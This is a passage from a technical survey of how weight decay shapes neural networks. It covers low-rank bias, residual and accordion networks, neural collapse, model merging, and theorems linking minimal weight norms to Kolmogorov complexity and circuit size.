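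Many networks are deeper than that, yet *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* reports that none of its experiments ended at a fit with too low a rank. It suggests two reasons. With enough data for the depth, the true function needs a smaller weight norm than such a fit does. Also, in any very deep network, a rank-one fit with a small weight norm is very sensitive to small changes in the weights, and this sensitivity grows with N faster than the network's depth alone would explain. Gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at such a point. Nobody has proved a similar result for fits with a rank between 1 and the true one.

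In one experiment the true rank was 2 and the number of layers varied. Networks within the same range of depths reached the same rank, and deeper ranges gave lower ranks. Within each range, the sum of squared weights rose almost linearly with depth, with a slope equal to the rank, as the formula predicts when both sides are multiplied by L. Beyond 25 layers training failed and all the weights went to zero. The experiment penalised the full sum of squares, not divided by L, so the penalty for any fit rose with depth. The more common error was too high a rank, which does less harm because a function with extra dimensions can come very close to the true one without becoming steep.

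### Residual networks

So far we have assumed that passing k numbers through a layer adds k to the squared norm of the weights. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input. A block with all weights at zero therefore passes its input on unchanged and adds nothing to the norm, so the reason for preferring few dimensions seems to disappear. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also use residual blocks.

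Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, showed that the preference can survive because such networks also have a matrix that feeds the inputs into the first block and another that reads out the result. Consider the linear case, with two matrices in each block. Let μ be the strength of weight decay on the blocks relative to that on the input and output matrices. As the number of blocks grows, a singular value σ of the whole network's matrix contributes

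$$\sigma\ \text{ if }\ \sigma\le\mu,\qquad \mu\big(1+\ln(\sigma/\mu)\big)\ \text{ if }\ \sigma>\mu .$$

Small singular values thus count linearly, as in the nuclear norm. Large ones count only logarithmically, because amplifying a signal slightly in each of many blocks incurs a smaller penalty than amplifying it only in the two outer matrices. With μ = 1, which is ordinary weight decay of uniform strength, the penalty is 4.77 for a matrix with singular values 4 and 4, and 3.20 for one with 9 and 0. If all these values are ten times smaller, the penalties are 0.8 and 0.9, so the first matrix now has the smaller penalty. In fully connected linear networks, rescaling both matrices by the same factor does not change which has the smaller penalty.

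For ReLU networks, Boix-Adsera let the number of blocks go to infinity and then μ go to zero. The penalty, divided by μ ln(1/μ), again ends up between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. In the construction behind the upper bound, the input matrix shrinks the signal, the middle blocks amplify the k numbers that matter, and the output matrix shrinks the result. Each amplified number adds to the penalty, so using fewer dimensions again keeps it lower. The theorem applies in a limit where weight decay is far weaker on the blocks than on the outer matrices, and the paper has no experiments testing how close practical networks come to that limit.

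### Learning functions in steps

A preference for few intermediate dimensions helps prediction if the true function also passes through few dimensions. Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out how much it helps. They consider an "accordion network", a chain of m two-layer networks, each with a wide hidden layer, joined by narrow connections of widths $d_0,d_1,\dots,d_m$. An ordinary deep network becomes an accordion network if each of its middle matrices is split into two factors, with the rank of the matrix as the width of the connection.

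Let $c_i$ be the two-layer cost of step i, with penalised biases, and $\rho_i$ its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The complexity of the whole chain is

$$\mathcal C=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{c_i}{\rho_i}\sqrt{d_i+d_{i-1}} .$$

Each step thus contributes its own cost multiplied by the stretching of all the other steps. With high probability over the training set,

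$$\sqrt{\text{test error}}-\sqrt{\text{training error}}\;\le\;\text{const}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C}{\sqrt N}}$$

plus a smaller term, where the errors are mean squared errors and the constant depends on the range of the inputs and outputs. If the training error is small, the test error is therefore at most of order $\mathcal C/\sqrt N$. The widths of the hidden layers do not appear. The number of steps does, but $\mathcal C$ typically grows only linearly with it, whereas many earlier bounds grow exponentially.

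The benefit is largest when an easy first step removes most of the dimensions. Suppose f applies a function g from 15 inputs to 3 numbers and then a function h from those 3 numbers to the outputs, and that g has eight bounded derivatives but h only two. A method that treats f as a single function has to learn a function of 15 inputs with only two bounded derivatives. The usual rate for such functions is $N^{-4/19}$, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 56,000 times as many examples. For an accordion network that minimises the training error plus a multiple of $\mathcal C$, Jacot and colleagues prove a rate of $N^{-2/5}$, which means about 320 times as many. The function of the distance from the origin is a favourable case because its first step, the squared distance, is perfectly smooth, and its second has only one input, so it can be quite rough without making the task hard.

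They tested this on artificial data, with random functions g and h of chosen smoothness. On some of these tasks the test error of deep networks fell faster with N than that of kernel methods and two-layer networks, and the advantage was greatest when h was rough and g smooth. Where g was the harder part, depth helped less. The measured rates agreed best with the formula

$$\text{test error}\sim N^{-\min\left\{\frac12,\;\frac{2\nu_g}{2\nu_g+d_{\text{in}}},\;\frac{2\nu_h}{2\nu_h+d_{\text{mid}}}\right\}},$$

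where $\nu_g$ and $\nu_h$ are the numbers of derivatives, and $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{mid}}$ the numbers of inputs to g and h. In the example this gives $N^{-1/2}$, somewhat better than the proved rate, but the measurements were too noisy to confirm the exact formula. The error bound was about ten million times too large when they computed it for trained networks, although it fell at roughly the same rate as the test error.

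The networks in these experiments had only ordinary weight decay, whereas the proved rate requires a penalty on $\mathcal C$ itself, which involves Lipschitz constants that are very hard to compute. Replacing them with the largest singular values of the weight matrices makes the penalty computable, but the guaranteed rate can then be much slower when several steps are hard. Jacot and colleagues suggest that large training steps keep the Lipschitz constants small without a penalty, but they have not proved this. The theorem also assumes infinitely wide hidden layers and a solution whose penalised loss is within a constant factor of the global minimum, and such a solution is likely to be hard to find in general.

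## What the penalty does to the weights and hidden features

Weight decay also brings many of a trained network's weight matrices close to low rank and makes the features (the outputs of a hidden layer) nearly identical for examples of the same class. The low rank comes partly from the structure of the gradients.

### Each example contributes a matrix of rank one

Let ρ = 2λ/L be the decay rate, so that a gradient step of size η multiplies every weight by 1 − ηρ. At a stationary point, where the gradient of the regularised loss is zero, the decay of each weight matrix balances the push from the data:

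$$\rho\,W_\ell=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i\,h_i^\top .$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector that enters layer ℓ on training example i, and $\delta_i$ holds the derivatives of that example's loss with respect to the layer's weighted sums. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, so the weight matrix is a sum of N rank-one matrices. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many patches of an image, so each example contributes one rank-one matrix per patch.

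A sum of 50,000 terms can have any rank, so the total has low rank only if the terms share directions. In a linear network with one output, $\delta_i$ points along the same line for every example, so every weight matrix has rank one. In nonlinear networks, clusters in the features can make the terms share directions. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, show that if the features at some layer take only K distinct values, each with one label, then every later weight matrix has rank at most K at a stationary point. If the features only come close to K values, the distance of a later matrix from rank K is at most a constant times the features' mean squared spread, divided by the strength of the penalty. The constant depends on how sharply the gradient changes with the features and may be large.

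### Small batches lower the rank further

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, trace a weight matrix back over the last n steps of SGD with batches of B examples:

$$W_T=(1-\eta\rho)^n\,W_{T-n}+\text{(updates from the last } n \text{ batches)}.$$

The first term fades as n grows, and the second has rank at most nB in a fully connected layer. Provided the size of the matrix settles down, it ends up within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

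$$\frac{B\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\eta\rho}.$$

For convolutions, the bound is multiplied by the number of patches. It requires no assumptions about the data and does not depend on the network's width, but it is loose. For a network 10,000 units wide, trained with batches of six and strong weight decay, the bound is about 7,100 at ε = 0.3. With batches of 128, a step size of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0005, all ordinary choices, it is nearly 5 million.

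The bound is more useful for predicting trends. Galanti and colleagues trained several kinds of network on small images and estimated the rank by counting the singular values above a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay all lowered the rank, though batch size had little effect without weight decay.

The same rank-one structure can prevent SGD from converging. Galanti and Poggio (2022), in *SGD Noise and Implicit Low-Rank Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, study when the regularised gradient of a ReLU network with one output and no biases can be zero on every possible batch. The gradient must stay zero when one example in a batch is swapped for another, so all examples must contribute the same matrix. In the first layer, example i contributes a column vector times its input $x_i^\top$. These products can be equal and non-zero only if all the inputs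 lie on one line through the origin. For any other data, the first-layer weights must be zero, and the network computes the zero function. With a constant step size, the weights of a useful network therefore keep changing. If the step size shrinks towards zero, the weights can converge to a point where the average gradient is zero but the gradients on individual batches are not.

### Equal norms and low stable rank

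Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, derive two more properties from the balance between decay and data. They call this balance "alignment" because the vector of all weights then points exactly opposite to the gradient of the unpenalised loss.

First, all layers have the same sum of squared weights. This follows from applying the rescaling argument for individual ReLU units to whole layers.

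The other property concerns the stable rank, which Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori define as $\|W\|_F$ divided by the largest singular value. (Other authors square this ratio.) It is 1 for a matrix of rank one and at most √n for an n-by-n matrix. For two classes, the logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1, the average over layers of the inverse stable rank is at least

$$e^{\,1-2/L}\,\rho^{\,1-1/L}.$$

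Stronger decay thus raises the guaranteed minimum, even for a network that classifies badly. In one experiment, the inverse stable rank rose with ρ while many training examples remained misclassified, so low rank alone does not show that a network has learned successfully. The guarantee is weak at ordinary decay strengths. With three layers and ρ = 0.0001, the guaranteed minimum is 0.003, but every matrix with 100 rows or columns already has an inverse stable rank of at least 0.1.

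They also measured six pretrained language models with up to 6 billion weights, which do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Most layers had norms of similar size, but the output matrices of the attention layers did not, and they have no explanation for this exception. The stable ranks were far below the dimensions of the matrices. This is less striking than it sounds, because stable rank as they define it cannot exceed 64 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, and is about 32 for a random one.

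### Adding two networks together

Weight decay also makes it possible to merge two networks trained on different tasks by adding their weights. Suppose the inputs of the two tasks are nearly orthogonal unit vectors, with inner products of size at most ε. Gradient steps only ever add multiples of the training inputs to the rows of the first weight matrix, so the second network's matrix W′ has little effect on an input x from the first task. After t steps,

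$$\|W'_t x\|\;\le\;(1-\eta\rho)^t\,\|W'_0x\|+\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho}.$$

The first term comes from the random starting weights. Without weight decay, these would remain and disturb the merged network. In a two-layer network with fixed output weights of total length at most 1, merging changes the output by no more than this bound. But with ρ = 0.0001, the second term is 10,000ε, so the guarantee is weak unless the inputs are almost exactly orthogonal.

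Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori tested merging in three-layer ReLU networks on artificial tasks with exactly orthogonal inputs. After 100,000 steps, weight decay had reduced the contribution of the starting weights by a factor of about 22,000, and the merged network nearly matched the training loss of the separate networks on both tasks. Merging failed when weight decay was too weak or when the two tasks gave different labels to similar inputs. The 2025 version of their paper also has a theorem for deep ReLU networks, but in the abstract of the 2026 AISTATS version, the merging result covers only two-layer ReLU and deep linear networks.

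They attribute merging to low rank, and the stable rank did fall at about the time merging began to work. But the proof for two-layer networks does not use low rank. It requires the two networks to respond to different directions, and each network could respond to many directions.

### Features under attraction and repulsion

The penalty can also be written in terms of features alone. In *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022) collect the features of all training examples at layer ℓ in a matrix $Z_\ell$, before the ReLU, and write $Z_\ell^\sigma$ for the same matrix after it. The smallest weights that turn one layer's features into the next are $W_\ell=Z_\ell(Z_{\ell-1}^\sigma)^+$, where the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. The sum of squared weights then becomes

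$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|Z_\ell\,(Z_{\ell-1}^\sigma)^+\big\|_F^2 .$$

Only two terms of the penalty contain the features of a given hidden layer. The first shrinks as the features get smaller, so it pulls them towards the origin and towards each other, most strongly in directions where the previous layer's signal is weak. The second pushes the features apart in the directions the next layer uses, because it shrinks as they grow in those directions. When a single number has to grow over two layers, attraction and repulsion balance where both layers multiply it by the same factor, as in a balanced ReLU unit. If the next layer doesn't use a feature, only the attraction acts on it and it shrinks to zero.

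Jacot and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 42 images of the digits 7, 8 and 9. The images formed one cluster per digit, and the 50 units in each hidden layer lined up along three rays. Units on the same ray can be merged into one without changing the function the network computes.

### Most layers of a deep network look alike

In very deep networks the same balance produces what Jacot calls a bottleneck structure. Since carrying k numbers takes about k in squared weights per layer, let the total for a function that passes through k dimensions be kL + c. The extra amount c does not have to grow with depth, so most layers can have only a small share of it. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* makes this precise for a network whose Jacobian has k non-zero singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$ at some input. For any fraction p, at least (1 − p)L layers are within a squared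 distance of

$$\frac{c-2\ln(\sigma_1\cdots\sigma_k)}{pL}$$

from a matrix with k singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If the numerator is 5 and the network has 100 layers, at least 80 of them are within 0.25. The theorem does not require a global minimum, only a total close to kL. In the 25-layer network that learned a rotation symmetry, two singular values stood out in the middle layers, matching the two numbers that the task requires.

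The features in these layers are also nearly k-dimensional, but only if they stay bounded. Jacot gives a function for which the networks with the smallest parameter norm have features that grow without limit as depth increases. Training with a large learning rate rules out such solutions, as it does the very sensitive rank-one fits.

### Neural collapse is often not the cheapest solution

In classification, clustering can go much further, in a pattern called neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the last-layer features of each class converge towards a single point. Measured from their common average, the class centres end up equally far away and at equal angles to one another. Three centres form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and ten span nine dimensions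 at angles of about 96°. Researchers later found similar patterns in earlier layers.

To analyse neural collapse, theorists assume that the early layers can produce any features. They treat the features at some layer as free variables, penalise them like weights, and study only the layers that follow. Collapse minimises the penalised loss when a single weight matrix follows the features, but often does not when there are several. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert, 2024) first showed this failure for the squared error, and *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extended the result to the usual classification loss.

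When the layers after the features are linear, the Schatten formula shows why. With ten classes and one example of each, collapse gives a ten-by-ten matrix of scores with nine equal singular values. If those values are 1, the correct class leads every other class by 1. The alternative arranges the classes in five pairs, with the two classes in each pair at opposite ends of their own axis. Each class then scores 1 for itself, −1 for its partner and 0 for the rest. It leads its partner by 2 and the others by 1, so the fit is at least as good, and the matrix has five singular values equal to 2.

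| Matrices, including the features | Penalty, collapse | Penalty, five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.94 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.07 |
| Limit | 9 | 5 |

With three or more matrices, the pairs have both a lower penalty and a better fit at any scale of the scores. In general, this argument shows that collapse is not optimal with three matrices and at least six classes, or with four or more matrices and at least four classes. Even two dimensions are enough for any number of classes, since the classes can be spaced evenly around a circle. Under a technical assumption, Garrod and Keating prove a similar result for ReLU layers with at least ten classes and at least five weight matrices after the features.

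In the pairs, each class still shrinks to a point, and only the symmetry of collapse is lost. Zangrando and colleagues prove that this shrinking is optimal for nonlinear networks under certain constraints on the architecture. They also show that a path of decreasing loss leads from almost every exact fit to this shrinking, though gradient descent may not follow that path.

### Why training reaches collapse anyway

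Garrod and Keating offer three reasons. First, when the penalty is weak, some collapsed solutions are stationary points with no downward curvature in any direction, so gradient descent can settle there. Second, the loss of these solutions is very close to the optimum when the penalty is weak, because every arrangement that separates the classes can fit almost perfectly with a very small penalty. Third, in wide networks, collapsed solutions occupy more of the weight space than lower-rank solutions. The weights that produce a given matrix of scores form a surface, whose dimension becomes proportional to the matrix's rank as width grows. For ten classes, the dimension of the collapsed surface approaches 9/5 times that of the surface for five pairs.

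The last part is a heuristic, as Garrod and Keating say, because training does not necessarily reach a larger surface more often. Their experiments are consistent with it, though, since collapse became more common as networks became wider and the penalty weaker. Strong weight decay can prevent collapse. On CIFAR-10, a residual network followed by linear layers, with a strong penalty on those layers, ended with only three singular values above one millionth, whereas collapse would give nine. A network with strong standard weight decay on all its weights also ended at low rank.

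Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, removed the penalty and found that depth alone can make collapse suboptimal. For weights of a given size, low-rank matrices produce larger scores, which lower the classification loss. They also proved that random starting weights in very wide networks push early training towards collapse, a cause that the count of dimensions leaves out. They suspect that the low-rank solutions generalise worse because their predictions are more confident but their classes are less separated (ten classes spaced evenly around a circle are only 36° apart).

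### Which kind of low rank goes with better prediction

If one weight matrix has rank k, the function passes through at most k dimensions at that layer. The converse fails, because a network with a single output computes a function of bottleneck rank at most 1 even if all its hidden weight matrices have full rank. Evidence that a function has low bottleneck rank therefore does not show that the network's weight matrices have low rank.

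The better evidence concerns functions. It comes from the experiments of Parkinson and colleagues and from the rates of learning that Jacot, Choi and Wen proved. Both show a benefit only when the target function varies in few directions or passes through few dimensions.

The evidence for weights is thinner. Among networks that all fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, Galanti and colleagues found lower ranks and higher test accuracy with smaller batches, but batch size affects much besides rank. They call the effect on generalisation "marginal". In *Towards Better Generalization*, Chen, Yi and Yang (2024) prove an error bound for two-layer networks that depends on the number of inputs plus the number of hidden units, instead of their product. With 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the bound is about ten times smaller. The proof assumes that the regularised gradient is small on every batch, which brings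 the first weight matrix close to rank one or two. The network then varies in only one or two directions, so the smaller bound helps only if such a function can fit the data.

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) connects low-rank weights with low-rank features in networks that predict numbers. On images from a driving simulator, the weights became low-rank and matched the features only with weight decay, but too much weight decay hindered learning. When the targets had fewer true dimensions than the network had outputs, the features had as many dimensions as the targets truly did.

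The timing of the fall in rank can also be evidence against low-rank weights as a cause of generalisation. In grokking, test accuracy jumps long after a network has fitted its training data. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracked the singular values of attention weights on two language-like tasks. Weight decay eventually brought one matrix almost to rank one, while without it the leading singular values stayed nearly equal. But on both tasks, the gap between the largest singular values was still small when the network began to generalise, and most of the fall in rank came afterwards. For modular arithmetic, the paper predicts that the fall in rank comes before generalisation.

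## Small weights as short programs

A function with few kinks, few directions or few intermediate dimensions is simple in a particular sense. Two recent theorems connect the size of a network's weights with broader kinds of simplicity, measured by how short a program or how small a circuit can compute the function.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, in some fixed programming language. A string counts as a function with no input. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very small K because a one-line program prints them, whereas a million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million. Fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings have a program that short. Changing the language changes K by at most the length of an interpreter for one language written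 in the other. No algorithm can compute K for every string.

Circuit size is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function of bits. A program can loop, but each gate in a circuit runs only once, so a short program may correspond to a huge circuit. For example, a few lines of code can multiply numbers of any length, but a circuit needs more gates for longer numbers. But a small circuit always gives a fairly short program, because about $2T\log_2 T$ bits are enough to list T gates and their connections.

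### Why a preference for short programs helps on many tasks

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use functions from the integers 0 to 18 to the same set to illustrate the need for an inductive bias. Suppose that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced modulo 19, fits just as well and gives f(0) = 9. Experience with earlier tasks does not solve the problem, because the same count applies to sequences of tasks. One has to assume in advance that the next task will resemble the previous ones.

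Solomonoff induction (1964) favours short programs. It gives every program that makes predictions an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Programs gain weight as they predict well. (No program may be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1.) The average assigns the data at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that any given program does, so its total loss in bits is at most ℓ higher than that program's, however long the data. For a program of 10,000 bits, the extra loss over a million predictions is at most 0.01 bits per prediction.

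The method is not computable. Its guarantee holds against all computable predictors at once and assumes nothing about the data, but it is useful only if some fairly short program predicts the data well.

An old objection is that "short" depends on the language, and for any preference one can design a language that gives the preferred functions short descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and propose measuring length relative to all the information a learner can already access, so that a program that downloads a large library counts as short. This makes the preference easier to defend, but also makes it depend on the learner.

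### The smallest network and the shortest program

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates K to the weights of looped transformers. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers again and again until it produces a signal to halt. The weights have fixed precision, which means that they come from a finite set of values. Let δ be the smallest non-zero size in this set. The smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can compute f is then

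$$\min_{\theta:\,f_\theta=f}\;\sum_{w\in\theta}w^2\;\sim\;\delta^2\,\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. This is the plain sum of squares, not divided by L, because a looped network has no fixed number of layers.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. In a network with S non-zero weights, a unit matters only if non-zero weights lead into and out of it, so at most about S units are useful, and the non-zero weights occupy S of roughly S² possible positions. With S = 1,000, listing each weight's row and column would take about 20,000 bits, but the order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 8,500 bits and leaves about 11,400. In general, the list takes about $S\log_2 S$ bits, plus a constant number per weight for the values. A fixed interpreter can run any network from such a list, so K is at most about $S\log_2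 S$, and S must be at least about $K/\log_2 K$. Each non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the sum of squares.

The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries of a large matrix, because storing one bit in the sign of each weight would take K weights, which is too many. In a matrix of a million entries, the position of a single non-zero weight conveys about 20 bits, while its sign conveys only one.

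The network then has to read its own weights. It keeps one pointer to a row of the matrix and another to a column. On each pass through the loop it reads one entry and moves the column pointer, and at the end of a row it also moves the row pointer. When the column pointer is at j, the unit responsible for row i computes

$$[\,W_{ij}+\delta r_i-\delta\,]_+,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for the current row and 0 for the others. Every entry is either 0 or δ, so this equals $W_{ij}$ in the current row and zero in all the others. Once the network has read the whole matrix, a fixed set of weights decodes the program and runs it one step per pass. Three attention heads, which copy information between positions, take the place of a computer's access to memory. Each pass also adds a blank position, so the memory never runs out.

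The pointers and reading units for a matrix with b rows and columns need about 11b more weights. These become negligible compared with the stored pattern as programs get longer, so the two halves of the proof give the same leading term.

The list of weights also leads to an error bound. With high probability over N training examples, the gap between test and training error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|\theta\|^2\log\|\theta\|^2}{N}},$$

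up to logarithmic factors, where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of squared weights. For 1,000 non-zero weights of size 1, the usual counting argument guarantees a gap below five percentage points from about 1.7 million examples. Musat describes the bound as new in concept rather than in strength.

### How much the theorem depends on fixed precision

If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, the sum of squares is the number of non-zero weights. So is the sum of absolute values, each raised to any positive power. The theorem therefore holds for all these penalties, not only l2. The representation costs of real-valued networks, by contrast, depend on squaring the weights and on being able to rescale them. Fixed precision mostly rules out rescaling, because dividing a weight of 1 by 3 gives a value that is not allowed.

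Without fixed precision, the norm is a poor guide to description length. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a network could store an entire body of text in the digits of a single, arbitrarily small weight. They also note that 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes far more bits to write as a fraction (1117/50,000, compared with 1/10).

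They tested the difference on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, by having them predict the next symbol in artificial languages, such as strings of correctly matched brackets. For each language, they started from a network that solves the task perfectly and used a genetic algorithm (random changes followed by selection) to alter the weights but not the architecture. The score was the training loss plus a penalty. The table shows the percentage by which the selected network's test loss exceeded the best possible value.

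| Language | Description length | l2 penalty | No penalty, size capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Two kinds of matched brackets | 0.0 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Nested addition | 0.1 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| A fragment of English | 0.8 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

The description-length penalty kept the networks close to perfect, while the l2 penalty let them drift away on the harder languages. Some drift is unavoidable, because an l2 penalty pushes every non-zero weight towards zero, even in a perfect network. The experiment does not contradict Musat's theorem, which excludes weights of unlimited precision, but it suggests that the l2 norm is a poor substitute for description length when such weights are allowed. Abudy and colleagues could not compare the two penalties under gradient descent, because their description length has no usable gradient.

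*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* objects that rescaling changes a network's norm but not its complexity. This does not affect the theorem because, like the representation cost, it concerns only the smallest-norm network for each function.

### How large is large enough?

The theorem is asymptotic, and its formula can be far off for programs of realistic length. For a million-bit program stored in weights of −1, 0 and 1, the formula gives a sum of squares of about 50,000. The best matrix for the construction has about 4,200 rows and columns and about 115,000 non-zero entries. The units that read the matrix bring the total to about 160,000, more than three times the formula's figure, before counting the weights that run the program. The network also needs nearly 18 million passes to read the matrix, and the norm does not count this time.

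Finer precision makes the mismatch much worse. If δ is 0.01, the formula gives about 5 for the same program, but the construction still uses weights of size 1 for its pointers, and these alone contribute around 9,000. A better construction might give a smaller total, but the theorem does not guarantee one at this size.

The logarithm in the formula looks like another obstacle, since a penalty proportional to K/log K is not a penalty on K. Musat shows that a suitable strength of weight decay makes up for it. Let the loss be the number of bits needed to encode the training labels given the network's predictions, and let C be the smallest possible total of this loss and K. If the penalty is λ times the sum of squares, with

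$$\lambda\sim\delta^{-2}\log_2 C,$$

then the best network also achieves a total of about C, again in the limit of long programs. C is unknown, but a rough guess is enough. For δ = 1, a total of one million bits calls for λ ≈ 20, and two million for λ ≈ 21. The network need not compute the same function as the shortest description, only achieve nearly the same total length.

All this concerns the best network, and typical networks are another matter. One can read weight decay as a prior belief that the weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution. It would be convenient if such draws produced each function with a probability close to $2^{-K}$, as random programs do, but Musat's preliminary study of weight priors suggests that they do not. A theorem in the same paper covers all priors that draw the weights independently from one distribution. As the number of weights grows, the expected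 number of non-zero weights may also grow without limit. The norm then exceeds any fixed bound almost surely, so cheap networks practically never occur. If the expected number stays finite, the network almost surely produces no output at all, because a non-zero weight that writes a signal has to meet another that reads it. With a million weights of which 100 are non-zero on average, the chance that the network ever produces an output or halts is at most 2 per cent. (The theorem concerns this limit. For networks of fixed size with random weights, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports a bias towards simple Boolean functions.)

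### Residual networks and circuit size

In November 2025 Jacot proved a related result for residual networks with real-valued weights, with circuits in place of programs. A binary circuit can only approximate a real-valued function, and a smaller permitted error ε may require a larger circuit. The function's circuit norm for an exponent γ is the smallest c for which a circuit of size at most $(c/\varepsilon)^\gamma$ is enough for every ε.

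If γ is greater than 2, the functions with a circuit norm of at most 1 form a nearly convex set, in the sense that the average of any number of them has a circuit norm below some constant that depends only on γ. This is because one can estimate the average of even a million functions from a random sample of them, without computing every one. The error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε² samples. The threshold of 2 for γ comes from this exponent.

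Computing every sampled function to full accuracy would still take too much computation. Jacot's proof uses many rough circuits and only a few accurate ones, which correct the rough ones. With γ = 4, halving the error makes each circuit 16 times larger. But the corrections also get smaller, so an eighth as many samples are enough, and each level of accuracy takes only twice as much computation as the one before. The finest level then accounts for about half the total, and the whole average takes little more computation than a single accurate circuit. Below γ = 2, the sampling would take more computation than the circuits.

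Near-convexity matters because finding the smallest circuit is a hard search problem. For γ > 2, one can rewrite the problem, up to constants and under some further conditions, as an l1-penalised choice from an infinite list of building blocks, much like the convex neural networks of 2005. The number of blocks grows exponentially with their size, so the search may still take far too long.

To connect circuits with networks, let block ℓ of a residual network add $W_\ell[V_\ell z]_+$ to its input z. Apart from similar terms for the input and output matrices, Jacot measures the weights by

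$$\Omega(\theta)=\Bigg(\sum_\ell\Big(\sum_{k,i,j}s_{\ell k}\,|W_{\ell,ki}|\,|V_{\ell,ij}|\,c_{\ell-1,j}\Big)^{2/3}\Bigg)^{3/2}.$$

Here $c_{\ell-1,j}$ is the largest possible magnitude of the j-th number entering the block, and $s_{\ell k}$ measures how sensitive the network's final output is to the k-th number leaving it. For any γ above 2, a circuit of size at most a constant times $(\Omega/\varepsilon)^\gamma$ can approximate the network to within ε. Conversely, a network can simulate a circuit by replacing AND with a minimum, OR with a maximum and NOT with a change of sign, and Ω then grows with the size of the circuit.

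The two directions match only up to squaring. If a function is regular enough and its smallest circuits grow a thousandfold for every tenfold reduction in error (an exponent of 3), minimising Ω is guaranteed to find networks that correspond to circuits growing about a millionfold (an exponent of 6). The gap is smaller for chains of smooth steps. If each step has 15 inputs and three bounded derivatives, the best exponent is 5 and the guaranteed one is 6, rather than the 10 that squaring would give.

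Ω is a weighted l1 quantity, and weight decay does not minimise it. The proof relies on both the l1 form and the factors c and s. It can turn a network into a circuit by dropping connections at random, with probabilities that depend on their absolute weights, so the sum of absolute weights determines how many connections have to stay. The sum of squares can be much smaller. For a unit with 10,000 input weights of 0.01, it is 1, while the sum of absolute weights is 100. The factors c and s account for the extra precision a weight needs if it multiplies a large signal or if later blocks amplify its effect, whereas the l2 norm treats all weights alike.

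Fully connected networks give a further reason to doubt that the l2 norm could measure circuit size. As their depth grows, the l2 representation cost approaches a value no higher than the bottleneck rank. This rank is at most 1 for any function with a single output, however large a circuit the function needs. Ω is closer to the complexity $\mathcal C$ of accordion networks, which bounds Ω from above up to factors that depend on the intermediate dimensions.

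Jacot also derives an error bound from the circuit norm. If the training error is close to zero, the mean squared test error shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-2/(2+\gamma)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For γ just above 2, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many examples, and for γ = 4 about 1,000 times as many.

### From these theorems to trained networks

| | Musat | Jacot |
|---|---|---|
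| Network | One block, repeated until it halts | Residual blocks, each used once |
| Weights | From a fixed finite set | Any real numbers |
| Measure of size | Sum of squares, or of any other power | Weighted sum of absolute values |
| Complexity | Shortest exact program | Smallest approximating circuit |
| Agreement | Exact leading term | Up to squaring |

Musat's theorem would apply to ordinary training only if trained networks had coarse weights, many of them exactly zero. Most networks train with real-valued weights at fairly high precision, and weight decay shrinks individual weights without setting them to zero. It can remove whole units, as in two-layer ReLU networks, but the remaining units may still use all their connections. Networks with very coarse weights, such as those compressed to four bits, come closer to meeting the assumptions. Ordinary transformers also use each block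 once and learn from many labelled examples, and Musat leaves open how to adapt the theorem to that setting.

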